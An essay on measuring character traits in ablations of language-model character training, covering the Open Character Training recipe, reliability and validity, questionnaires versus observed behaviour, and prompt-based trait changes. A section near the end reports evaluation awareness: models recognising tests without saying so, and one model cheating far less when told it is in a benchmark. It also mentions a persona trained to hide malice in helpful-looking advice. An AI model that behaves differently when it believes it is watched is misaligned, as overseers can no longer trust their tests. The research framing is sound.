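# Measuring Character Traits as Outcomes in Training Ablations

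## What an ablation of character training measures

Character training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model on a smaller, purpose-made body of text) that gives the model's assistant a chosen set of traits, values and manners. A developer may want an assistant that is warm, candid or curious, whatever the user asks about. A prompt can produce something similar for one conversation. But character training, as Lambert explains in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and so changes the personality from which every conversation starts. Anthropic introduced the practice with its Claude 3 models, aiming at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. OpenAI trains its models towards a public document of desired behaviour, the Model Spec.

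Researchers usually use ablations to find out which parts of a training recipe affect the outcome. An ablation removes or changes one part of training and compares the result with the full version. In much of machine learning, this comparison is fairly simple because the outcome is accuracy on a benchmark. But researchers have no agreed way to score a character trait, such as how loving an assistant is, so the result of the ablation depends on the measure as well as on the training.

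### The Open Character Training pipeline

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small, freely downloadable models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) into each of eleven personas. Eight are mostly manners of speaking (sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic). The other three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona is candid and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" is gentle and deeply loves all living beings, and "misaligned" hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

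Each persona begins as a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the loving persona includes "I gently acknowledge and validate the feelings and experiences of others". Training on a constitution takes two stages.

In the distillation stage, a stronger model (GLM 4.5 Air) acts as the teacher. It reads the constitution in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and answers a large set of user prompts in character. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompts without those instructions. For each prompt, the researchers label the teacher's answer "chosen" and the student's "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the student's weights to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The constitution never appears in this training data, so the student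 has to learn to answer in character without being told to. Some of the prompts come from a general-purpose dataset, and the team produced about 500 more for each persona, fifty for every statement in the constitution.

In the introspection stage, the student writes its own training data. It responds a thousand times to each of ten reflective requests, including a letter to an earlier version of itself and a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The team then fine-tunes the student on these 12,000 transcripts, this time training it to reproduce the text. *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025) describes the material as the model explaining itself or talking itself through scenarios. The team hoped the student would fill in details of the character that a list of ten statements leaves out.

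### Two arms and one question

An obvious ablation tests what the introspection stage contributes. One arm, or training condition, gets the full pipeline, and the other stops after distillation. Arms can also differ in content while the recipe stays fixed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the same recipe in every arm, with a different constitution in the teacher's system prompt for each.

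Removing a stage usually removes more than one thing. The introspection stage adds both self-reflection and, on average, about 8 million tokens (word fragments) of extra training. If the full arm turns out more loving, either could be the reason. Separating them would require another arm trained on the same amount of some other text. Maiya and colleagues propose varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data. Even if the arms are exactly right, somebody still has to decide whether the model is more loving.

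An example prompt in the paper's appendix shows how awkward this is. The user writes that their grandfather is in hospital and does not have much time left. Before any character training, Llama 3.1 8B's reply contains sympathy followed by seven numbered suggestions, including palliative care and funeral planning. After distillation with the loving constitution, the list is gone. The reply contains reassurance that the user's feelings are valid, a remark about memory and legacy, and an offer to listen. After the full pipeline, the reply is shorter still, with an expression of sorrow and a question about which memories of the grandfather the user treasures most.

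Readers could disagree about whether the distillation-only reply or the full-pipeline reply is more loving. A reader who counts explicit validation of feelings would choose the distillation-only reply, while one who counts questions about the other person would choose the full-pipeline reply. They are judging the same trait by different indicators. The trait is the disposition of interest, here lovingness, which nobody observes directly. An indicator is an observable behaviour that a researcher treats as a sign of the trait, and the score is the number that a procedure assigns to the indicator.

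These steps should be kept separate because each can go wrong without the others. If a procedure counts questions carelessly, the score is a poor record of the indicator. Even an accurate count is a bad indicator of the trait when the model has picked up the habit of ending every reply with a question, whatever the topic.

### Four kinds of measure

The most familiar measure is the self-report questionnaire, in which the model answers items about itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a careful example. Its items have five answer options and use "I tend to" rather than "I feel". The model answers each item in a fresh conversation, and the score is an average over thirty repetitions. An item for the loving persona might read "I tend to acknowledge a user's feelings before I offer advice."

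Maiya and colleagues devised a trait choice test to avoid self-report. A system prompt names two traits, say "gentle" and "blunt", and tells the model to adopt one for the whole conversation without revealing which. The model then answers an ordinary user request, and a second model reads the answer and infers which trait the first chose. The team calls the outcome "revealed preferences". They compute an Elo score for each trait from many thousands of these contests among 144 traits. As in chess, a higher score means more wins against comparable opponents.

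Researchers can also skip the choice and have the replies rated directly. A judge model, which is a language model instructed to rate or compare other models' outputs, might get the reply about the grandfather and the question "From 1 to 5, how strongly does this reply acknowledge the user's feelings?" Human raters can answer the same question, but they cost more. Another option is a trained classifier, a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples to tell which persona a reply most resembles. It is given only the reply, without a question.

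The remaining measure uses the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model produces a reply, instead of the text. Researchers average the activations over replies that show a trait and subtract the average over replies that suppress it. They call the resulting direction a persona vector. The item could again be the message about the grandfather. The score is how far the model's activations lie along the persona vector for being loving as it replies, which is called their projection onto that vector.

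### Reliability and validity

Psychologists' vocabulary for test scores carries over fairly well to language models. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so a model with unchanged weights can answer the same questionnaire differently from one run to the next. The standard index of reliability, which Krajcsi (2026) sets out in *Reliability and statistical power*, is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance of the observed scores, which includes measurement error. A value of 0.9 means that 90% of the variance in the observed scores reflects real differences between the people or models tested.

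Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the trait the measure is named for. A questionnaire could return the same lovingness score every day even if that score had nothing to do with how the model treats a grieving user. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Running the questionnaire twice tests reliability, while comparing its scores with ratings of actual replies comes much closer to testing validity.

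The questionnaire and the judge could agree on which models are loving and still both be measuring flattery, if each gives high marks to any model that flatters. Campbell and Fiske therefore required both convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits give distinguishable results.

Their reason was that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that part of a score comes from the trait and part from the procedure, whatever trait it measures. They cite an old case in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices, a stronger correlation than one would expect between the qualities themselves. Presumably the raters' general impression of each teacher affected both ratings. Similarly, a judge model's overall favorable assessment of a reply could affect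 its scores for separate traits.

To expose such leaks, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating every correlation. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) This is the multitrait-multimethod table. They illustrated it with invented numbers, and a corner of their example, with new labels, looks like this:

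| | Warmth, questionnaire | Candour, questionnaire | Warmth, judge | Candour, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warmth, questionnaire** | (.89) | | | |
| **Candour, questionnaire** | .51 | (.89) | | |
| **Warmth, judge** | .57 | .22 | (.93) | |
| **Candour, judge** | .22 | .57 | .68 | (.94) |

The bracketed figures are reliabilities. The two values of .57 are the convergent correlations, since each links the same trait across both methods. They must be well above zero. They should also exceed the correlations that share neither trait nor method, and they do (.57 against .22). A more demanding requirement is that they exceed the correlations between different traits within one method. The questionnaire narrowly meets this requirement (.57 against .51), but the judge does not, because its warmth scores correlate more strongly with its candour scores (.68) than with the questionnaire's warmth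 scores. This happens even though every reliability in the table is excellent. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure typical of real tests. A further requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, can be checked only with at least three traits.

Researchers still use the table. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies its first three requirements to language models that simulate users, with six facets of personality and three pairs of methods. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the table's raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error, and that the original guidelines included no formal significance tests.

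### Sensitivity to change

A more basic difficulty for an ablation is that the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table are calculated across individuals, in this case different models, so they show whether a measure ranks those models correctly. An ablation compares two versions of the same model, which requires a measure that is sensitive to change, meaning that its score changes when training changes the trait.

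Medical researchers encountered this distinction with questionnaires on quality of life. Kirshner and Guyatt (1985), in *A methodological framework for assessing health indices*, separated measures that discriminate between subjects from measures that evaluate change over time, and argued that the requirements for the two often compete. The same can happen with models. Suppose no ordinary assistant ever asks after the user's family. An item about this behavior is useless for ranking ordinary assistants, and a psychometrician who wanted a good ranking would delete it, but scores on it might rise sharply after training on the loving constitution.

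A questionnaire can also rank models correctly for reasons that do not carry over to an ablation. It might order twenty-five models by warmth exactly as human readers would, perhaps because each developer's training shaped both how its model answers users and how the model describes itself. Further fine-tuning may then change the answers but not the self-description, and the questionnaire would not detect the change. Fine-tuning could just as easily change the self-description but not the answers. This is a real concern with the introspection stage, which trains the model on thousands of descriptions of its own character.

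A measure that is reliable across a varied pool of models may still be unreliable across fine-tuned versions of a single model. Krajcsi stresses that the usual reliability index depends on how much the individuals differ as well as on the noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the true variance among models from many developers is 9. Reliability is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among several fine-tuned versions of one model, the true variance might be only 0.25, and the same measure with the same noise would have a reliability of 0.2.

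Coarse scales cause a related problem. Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, constructs two scales that agree substantially over ten people, although one gives eight of them the same score. If a scale gives both arms of an ablation the same score in this way, it doesn't detect the difference between them.

A measure can also show a dependable average effect yet rank individuals poorly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, drew attention to laboratory tasks with this property. In the Stroop task, nearly everyone is slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, so the average slowing is easy to demonstrate. But people differ little in how much they slow, so their ranking is unstable from one session to the next. A measure with mediocre reliability across models may therefore still be useful for comparing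 arms, although *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability also weakens observed differences between groups.

Responsiveness is the medical literature's term for a measure's sensitivity to change. The COSMIN group, which sets standards for health questionnaires, treats it as the validity of change scores. Mokkink and colleagues defended that view in their reply to Angst in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness* (2011). They wrote that if a treatment produces an effect of zero, either the treatment does nothing or the measure is unresponsive, and the zero alone is not enough to tell which. An ablation that finds no difference between its arms has the same ambiguity.

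Angst reasonably countered that if two questionnaires are given to the same patients at the same times, any difference in how far the scores move must come from the questionnaires, so the one that moves further is more responsive. Mokkink and colleagues replied with three imaginary instruments that show effects of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15 after a treatment expected to have a moderate effect. The one at 0.4 is probably the best, and the one at 0.8 may be registering change in people who have not changed. They seem to be right, and this matters for character training, where it is tempting to adopt whichever measure separates the arms most.

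Their remedy is to state in advance how large a change to expect and then check the measure against it. For the loving persona, a researcher could start with a comparison that ought to show a big change, such as the original model against the same model after the whole pipeline. If the measure doesn't change there, it is clearly unfit for the ablation. Even if it does, it could still miss the difference between distillation alone and the full pipeline, which may be a good deal smaller.

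## Questionnaires: what 25 models said of themselves and what they did

A language model that takes the same personality questionnaire twice usually produces two similar profiles, and different models produce recognisably different ones. This consistency makes questionnaires attractive for ablations, as does the fact that they take little compute to run on every arm. Their usefulness depends on whether a model that describes itself as cautious, for example, also behaves more cautiously than other models.

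Earlier studies mostly found a poor match, but they used questionnaires written for people. Contreras pointed out that this could mean that a model's self-description has little to do with its behaviour, or that human trait words don't describe how models differ. Contreras therefore wrote new items about things that language models in particular do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. If the mismatch persisted with these items, the human trait words could not be the cause.

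### Building the questionnaire

Contreras began with twelve dimensions on which earlier research had found that models vary, including sycophancy, refusal, hedging and warmth. Each dimension got twenty direct items, which are statements rated on a five-point scale of agreement, and five scenario items, which describe a user's request and offer four possible replies, for a total of 240 direct items and 60 scenarios. One direct item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half of the items describe the opposite tendency, such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". Models uniformly reject anything that sounds like a confession, so Contreras worded an item about refusing too often as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

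In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item thirty times. They included the leading models at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and smaller ones such as Phi 4.

Contreras then sorted the direct items by factor analysis. This technique looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together from model to model, and treats each group as the sign of one underlying dimension, or factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Contreras settled on five factors and kept the 100 items that loaded clearly on one of them:

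- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the situation
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- Guardedness: caution and refusal
- Boldness: originality, confidence and opinions
- Verbosity: preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help

Choosing five factors was partly a judgement call. The statistical rule that Contreras had registered in advance suggested nineteen, most of them tiny, but the five-factor solution was easier to interpret and more repeatable.

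### How consistent the answers were

Cronbach's alpha is the usual index of whether the items on a scale belong together. For a scale of k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total, and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more. Suppose ten items each have a variance of 1 and correlate .57 with one another. Their total has a variance of about 61 instead of 10, and alpha is .93. The Boldness scale, which has ten items, has this alpha, the lowest of the five scales. Deference has the highest, .974. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a scale of 29 items, the length of the Responsiveness scale, would reach .93 with an average correlation of only .3.

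To measure the split-half congruence of the factors, Contreras ran the factor analysis on the first fifteen runs and again on the last fifteen, then compared each factor's two lists of loadings using Tucker's coefficient. This coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it equals 1 when the same items load in the same proportions. Researchers conventionally treat .95 or more as equivalence, and the lowest of the five values was .957.

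Both halves came from the same 25 models, so the high congruence mainly shows that the models answer consistently. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models and refitted the factors, Verbosity's congruence with the original solution fell to .611.

A high alpha across models also does not imply a high alpha within a single model. When Contreras computed alpha within each model, treating the thirty runs as thirty respondents, most values were close to zero, because runs of an unchanged model have no real differences that would make the item scores vary together.

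### Comparing the answers with behaviour

Contreras sampled behaviour with twenty everyday prompts, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each prompt from every model, 2,500 in all. In one prompt, a user plans to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for twenty minutes and asks for thoughts, which gives the model a chance to defer or object. In another, the user only asks when the Roman Empire fell.

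Raters scored each reply on five statements, one per factor. The statement for Guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked", and half the time, at random, raters saw a reversed version. The 151 human raters gave 906 ratings of 300 replies, typically 37 ratings per model. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all 2,500 replies except those from their own developer's models.

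The correlations across the 25 models were as follows:

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
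| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and judges agreed fairly well, with a mean correlation of .51, so the models differed in ways outside observers could see. The models' self-reports captured almost none of these differences, and their mean correlation with the human ratings was .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18).

The last column corrects for unreliability. Human ratings are noisy, and noise in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The standard correction, which goes back to Spearman in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

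corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human scores by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and correlating the halves. For Verbosity, the human scores had a reliability of .31, while the self-report scores had a reliability of about .99. Even if self-report matched behaviour perfectly, the expected correlation would therefore be only about .56, the square root of .31 × .99. The observed correlation was .40, which is 71% of that maximum.

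Unreliable ratings don't explain the result for guardedness. Of the five traits, it had the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between people and judges, yet its corrected correlation is still −.18. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above.

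The correction accounts for noisy raters but not for the small number of models, which leaves the uncorrected correlation of .40 for Verbosity with an interval from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of that size would take about fifty models. Some measures that need no raters also cast doubt on Verbosity. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words (.12), although their scores were somewhat more strongly related to how often they offered further help (.35).

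The negative result for Guardedness probably depends on the choice of prompts more than its high reliability suggests. Most of the twenty prompts, such as a question about the Roman Empire, arguably give a model little opportunity to be guarded. On the four that do, including one about magic mushrooms as a treatment for depression, the correlation for Guardedness rises to .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. On the four prompts meant for Responsiveness, however, the correlation falls from .18 to −.42, and the human ratings for those prompts had a reliability of about zero. Four prompts are too few to support either figure.

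### Judges and self-report on responsiveness

A questionnaire that agrees with a judge model may not agree with people, so using a judge to save money on validation is risky. In Contreras's results for Responsiveness, self-report correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. Anyone who had used only the judges would have concluded that the scale worked.

Superficial features such as length don't seem to explain the correlation between self-report and judges' ratings, which rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Contreras suggests that similar training has given models a shared standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would shape both their self-descriptions and their ratings of other models.

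This remains a conjecture, since the evidence for any special link between judges and self-report is thin. If self-report, people and judges all reflect a single trait and differ only in how much noise they add, the correlation between self-report and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is only .18, but with 25 models the interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single shared factor remains possible. Comparing .53 with .18 directly gives p = .04, but this is one of five possible tests and is not corrected for multiple comparisons.

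### Self-report against the probability of replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by ranking the traits within each model rather than ranking models on a trait. They gave eight open models two questionnaires about ten basic values, such as hedonism and power, and two about the Big Five, the standard human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

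To measure behaviour, Song and colleagues computed the probability each model assigned to five prewritten replies to each of 104 real queries. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and a reply was labelled with a value or trait if its ratings correlated with that value or trait. A model scored high on a value if it assigned relatively high probability to the replies with that label.

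The two values questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly (an average correlation of .74), and the two personality questionnaires ranked the five traits similarly (.77). The correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities were much lower, from .11 to .31. Correlations across only five traits are very unstable, and for single models they ranged from −.80 to .90, but the difference between the two kinds of correlation was statistically significant for both values and traits.

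The probability of a prewritten reply is not the same as what a model would write. Longer replies are also automatically less probable, but the gap remained after a correction for length. The same comparison worked in people. Those whose questionnaires showed a particular value tended to identify with the replies labeled with that value, so the replies and the questionnaires have something in common, at least for humans.

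Song and colleagues also suggest that questionnaire answers look so coherent partly because the items contain obvious clues to what they measure, so a model can identify the theme and answer all the items on it alike. When they rewrote the items to hide the theme, the answers became less consistent. A high alpha may therefore partly reflect how easily a model can identify which items belong together.

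### Effects of format and response habits

If a questionnaire measures a disposition, changing the format of its items should not change the results much. Contreras's direct and scenario items covered the same twelve dimensions, but the models' ranking on one was unrelated to their ranking on the other, with a mean correlation of −.067. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, convergent validity is missing even between two kinds of self-report.

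According to Contreras's literature review, Gupta and colleagues found that changes to the order of the options, the direction of the scale and the wording of the prompt could nearly reverse a model's profile. Song and colleagues therefore presented every scale in both directions and averaged the answers. Contreras shuffled the scenario options but kept the agreement scale in a single order.

Models also tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. According to Contreras's summary, Dorner and colleagues found models endorsing both an item and its opposite, with an effect of up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Contreras found the same pattern in the Extraversion items of a standard Big Five questionnaire, where the models averaged 3.89 on forward items (those worded towards extraversion) and 3.26 on reversed items. Alpha was .932 for the forward items alone but only .167 when the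 reversed items were included.

The usual protection against a habit of agreeing is to word half of each scale in reverse, so that the habit cancels out. Contreras did this for the twelve planned dimensions, but the protection was lost when the factor analysis regrouped the items. In the published scoring key, every item on a given scale counts in the same direction. A model scores high on Guardedness, Boldness or Verbosity by agreeing with the items, and high on Responsiveness or Deference by disagreeing with them. On the Responsiveness scale, disagreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" counts as responsive, and so does disagreeing with an item about following instructions exactly as stated.

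A general tendency to agree would therefore lower a model's Responsiveness and Deference and raise its other three scores. The three sizeable correlations among the scores fit this pattern: −.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, −.64 between Deference and Guardedness, and .43 between Responsiveness and Deference. The other correlations are weak, so this tendency can't fully explain the scores. Contreras accepts that the tendency may have inflated the scales' consistency. It also weakens the study's broader conclusion. If some of the scales partly measure agreement, their failure to predict behaviour is less surprising, and a balanced questionnaire might predict it better.

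An earlier version of the analysis failed to reverse-score some items and reported a positive correlation between self-reported and observed Guardedness. The correlation disappeared once Contreras fixed the error.

Models also tend to give the socially desirable answer. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by changing only the number of items in each prompt. With twenty Big Five items per prompt instead of one, GPT-4's answers moved towards the desirable end of every trait by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. The size of the shift varied a lot between models, and Llama 2's answers hardly moved. Reversing all the items roughly halved the shift in GPT-4, so a habit of agreeing explains at most part of it.

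Desirable answering could explain why all 25 models in Contreras's data scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on Deference. Contreras reads these scores as every model rejecting a deferential description of itself. But a low score comes from agreeing with 26 statements, many of them flattering, such as "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information". A model could agree with all of these simply because they describe a good assistant. Scores bunched at one end of a scale also leave little room for differences between models, or between the arms of an ablation.

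One remedy is to make the model choose between two equally attractive statements. Okada (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a Big Five questionnaire from thirty such pairs and tested it on nine models playing personas with known profiles. Each model answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make a good impression. Scores on ordinary agreement scales shifted a great deal between the two instructions, while scores on the matched pairs shifted much less and still recovered most of each persona's profile. This comparison doesn't show how far scores shift when nobody asks the model to make a good impression.

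Models may not always understate the same traits on questionnaires. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes work in which models did not report hedonism directly but expressed it in response to indirect prompts. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with hedonism ranking lower in the reply probabilities than in the longer values questionnaire for all eight models. Because studies disagree about the direction of the error, it would be hard to correct questionnaire scores by a fixed amount.

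### Whether a recognised test changes the answers

Salecha and colleagues attributed the shift to models inferring that they were taking a personality test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, a single item produced a shift similar in size to the one from asking five items together. This second experiment is more convincing because seeing many items at once could affect the answers in other ways, such as by encouraging the model to be consistent.

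Contreras asked one item per conversation, so nothing built up from one item to the next. But the instructions told the model that it would see a statement to agree or disagree with and that no answer was correct or incorrect, so a current model would easily recognise a questionnaire.

Current models also recognise much subtler tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Its findings include evidence of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when one is being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

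A model may recognise an evaluation without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Opus 4.6 is also one of Contreras's 25 models, but each of its answers in that study was a single number, so searching them for signs of suspicion would have been useless.

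None of these AISI figures comes from a questionnaire, and a model that recognises a test may still answer as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

At least one recent model behaves differently when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment on one environment, and it measured actions, not self-descriptions. But a model that changes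 its actions this much probably also changes its questionnaire answers sometimes when it thinks it is being observed.

For an ablation, it matters most that both arms respond to the test in the same way. If the test inflates both arms' warmth scores by half a point, the difference between them is unchanged, provided that neither score reaches the top of the scale. But if character training also changes how far the model shifts its answers toward socially desirable ones, part of the difference comes from the test. Researchers could check for this by giving both arms the same items with and without a statement that the items are from a personality test.

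### Validity scales

Clinical psychologists have long worked with people who distort their answers, so their questionnaires contain validity scales, which are extra items or indices that flag careless, exaggerated or overly virtuous answers before anyone interprets the rest. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the idea to language models.

Twenty models answered test questions, mostly factual or reasoning tasks. After most answers, they chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli computed six indices from these choices, including how often a model kept wrong answers and how often it withdrew right ones. Cacioli called four models' confidence reports invalid because their patterns were so extreme. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 95% of its wrong answers. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged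 a modest .18 among the models that passed and −.20 among the four that failed.

These indices screen reports of confidence, and most of them need an answer key, which a statement about one's own warmth doesn't have. Indices for fixed responding, such as choosing the same option almost regardless of the item, would be the easiest to apply to trait questionnaires. Questionnaires could also include pairs of contradictory statements, which might have exposed the problem with Contreras's Responsiveness scale.

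Such a screen removes grossly distorted profiles, but the rest may still be uninformative. When Cacioli tested the system on artificial response patterns, a pattern with 80% of its answers completely random passed as valid.

### Change within one model

The best-known defence of questionnaires is the work of Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) reports that, in this work, larger models trained to follow instructions gave reliable and valid scores, and the researchers could use prompts to shape the profiles along chosen traits. Contreras adds that the same prompts changed the models' writing in the expected direction. This is closer to an ablation than anything in Contreras's own study, because the researchers changed a trait within one model and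 both its self-report and its behaviour changed.

Song and colleagues got a different result when they prompted their models to play a person from a particular demographic group. The questionnaire scores shifted much as scores differ among real people, but the probabilities of the replies did not shift to match. An ablation that relied on the questionnaire would have reported a change in character that did not appear in the replies.

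The two results may be compatible. A model prompted to show a trait has the same instruction for the questionnaire and the writing task, so both naturally reflect it. A model given a demographic description has to infer the traits, and it may do so only when a questionnaire item concerns them. Character training differs from both because the conversation contains no instruction, so the new disposition has to come from the weights.

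Contreras's weak correlations across models also leave open whether a questionnaire can detect a change within one model. Suppose that a model's self-report score equals its real behaviour plus a constant, and that the constant differs between models because their developers trained them to describe themselves differently. If the constants have nine times the variance of the behaviour, the correlation across models is only about .32. But the constant cancels out when one model is compared before and after training, so its score changes by as much as its behaviour does. This no longer holds if the training also changes the constant, as the introspection stage might.

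Random noise is unlikely to hide a change in self-description. The spread of Contreras's scores and their stability between runs suggest that a model's average over fifteen runs has a random error of about 0.06 points on the five-point scale, at least for Responsiveness and Deference. With thirty runs per arm, a difference of 0.2 points would stand out clearly, although small fine-tuned models might vary more between runs. To learn whether behaviour changes along with self-description, researchers have to alter a single model and measure both, as Han and colleagues did and as a later study did by steering models' risk preferences.

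## Interventions that change self-description without changing behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used prompts to alter models' traits and measured both self-report and behaviour. They gave twelve models, from a small version of Qwen 2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two questionnaires written for people: the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

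To measure behaviour, they adapted tasks from psychology experiments. In the Columbia Card Task, the model learns how many of 32 face-down cards win points and how many lose them, then states how many it would turn over. A losing card ends the game, so a higher number means more risk. In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then sees the same dilemma from a user who favours the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches. Other measures covered stereotyping, overconfidence, and whether a model reports the same confidence in an answer when asked again.

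Research on people predicts a direction for most links between these traits and tasks. For example, conscientious people tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. Qwen 3 235B matched the predicted direction for 82% of its links and was the only model whose interval excluded 50%.

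These percentages are weak evidence about the questionnaires' sensitivity to change. Han and colleagues looked for the links within each model, where scores varied only with temperature, chance and three bland system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant". None of these should alter a model's disposition much, so the questionnaires had little real change to detect.

### A prompt for agreeableness

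In their next experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the disposition. They gave each model a system prompt such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate" and compared its questionnaire answers and sycophancy with those under the bland prompts. For a second persona, disciplined and goal-oriented, they used the Self-Regulation Questionnaire and the card task. They phrased each persona in three styles taken from earlier research.

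The main result is a coefficient of 3.95 for agreeableness (p < .001) against 0.03 for sycophancy (p = .67). These numbers are not points on a five-point scale. Han and colleagues ran a logistic regression from the scores to the prompt, which estimates how well a score reveals whether the persona was present:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β × score + other terms.

Here p is the probability that the persona prompt was present, and the score is in standard deviations. A β of 3.95 means that each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona prompt was present by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, the multiplier is 1.03, so knowing how often a model gave in to the user barely helped predict which prompt it had.

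If the scores under each prompt follow a bell curve of the same width and the regression has no other terms, a β of 3.95 corresponds to two averages about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and a β of 0.03 to averages 0.03 standard deviations apart. This conversion is rough because the agreeableness coefficient comes from a regression that also included the other five traits, while the sycophancy regression included no other traits.

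Across the three styles of prompt, the coefficients were 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. The largest sycophancy coefficient was statistically significant, so at least one style probably had a small effect on behaviour. For the disciplined persona, the coefficients were 2.2 to 2.9 for self-regulation and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking, and none of the risk-taking coefficients were significant. The questionnaires were also an imprecise measure of which trait had changed, because the disciplined persona produced a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation.

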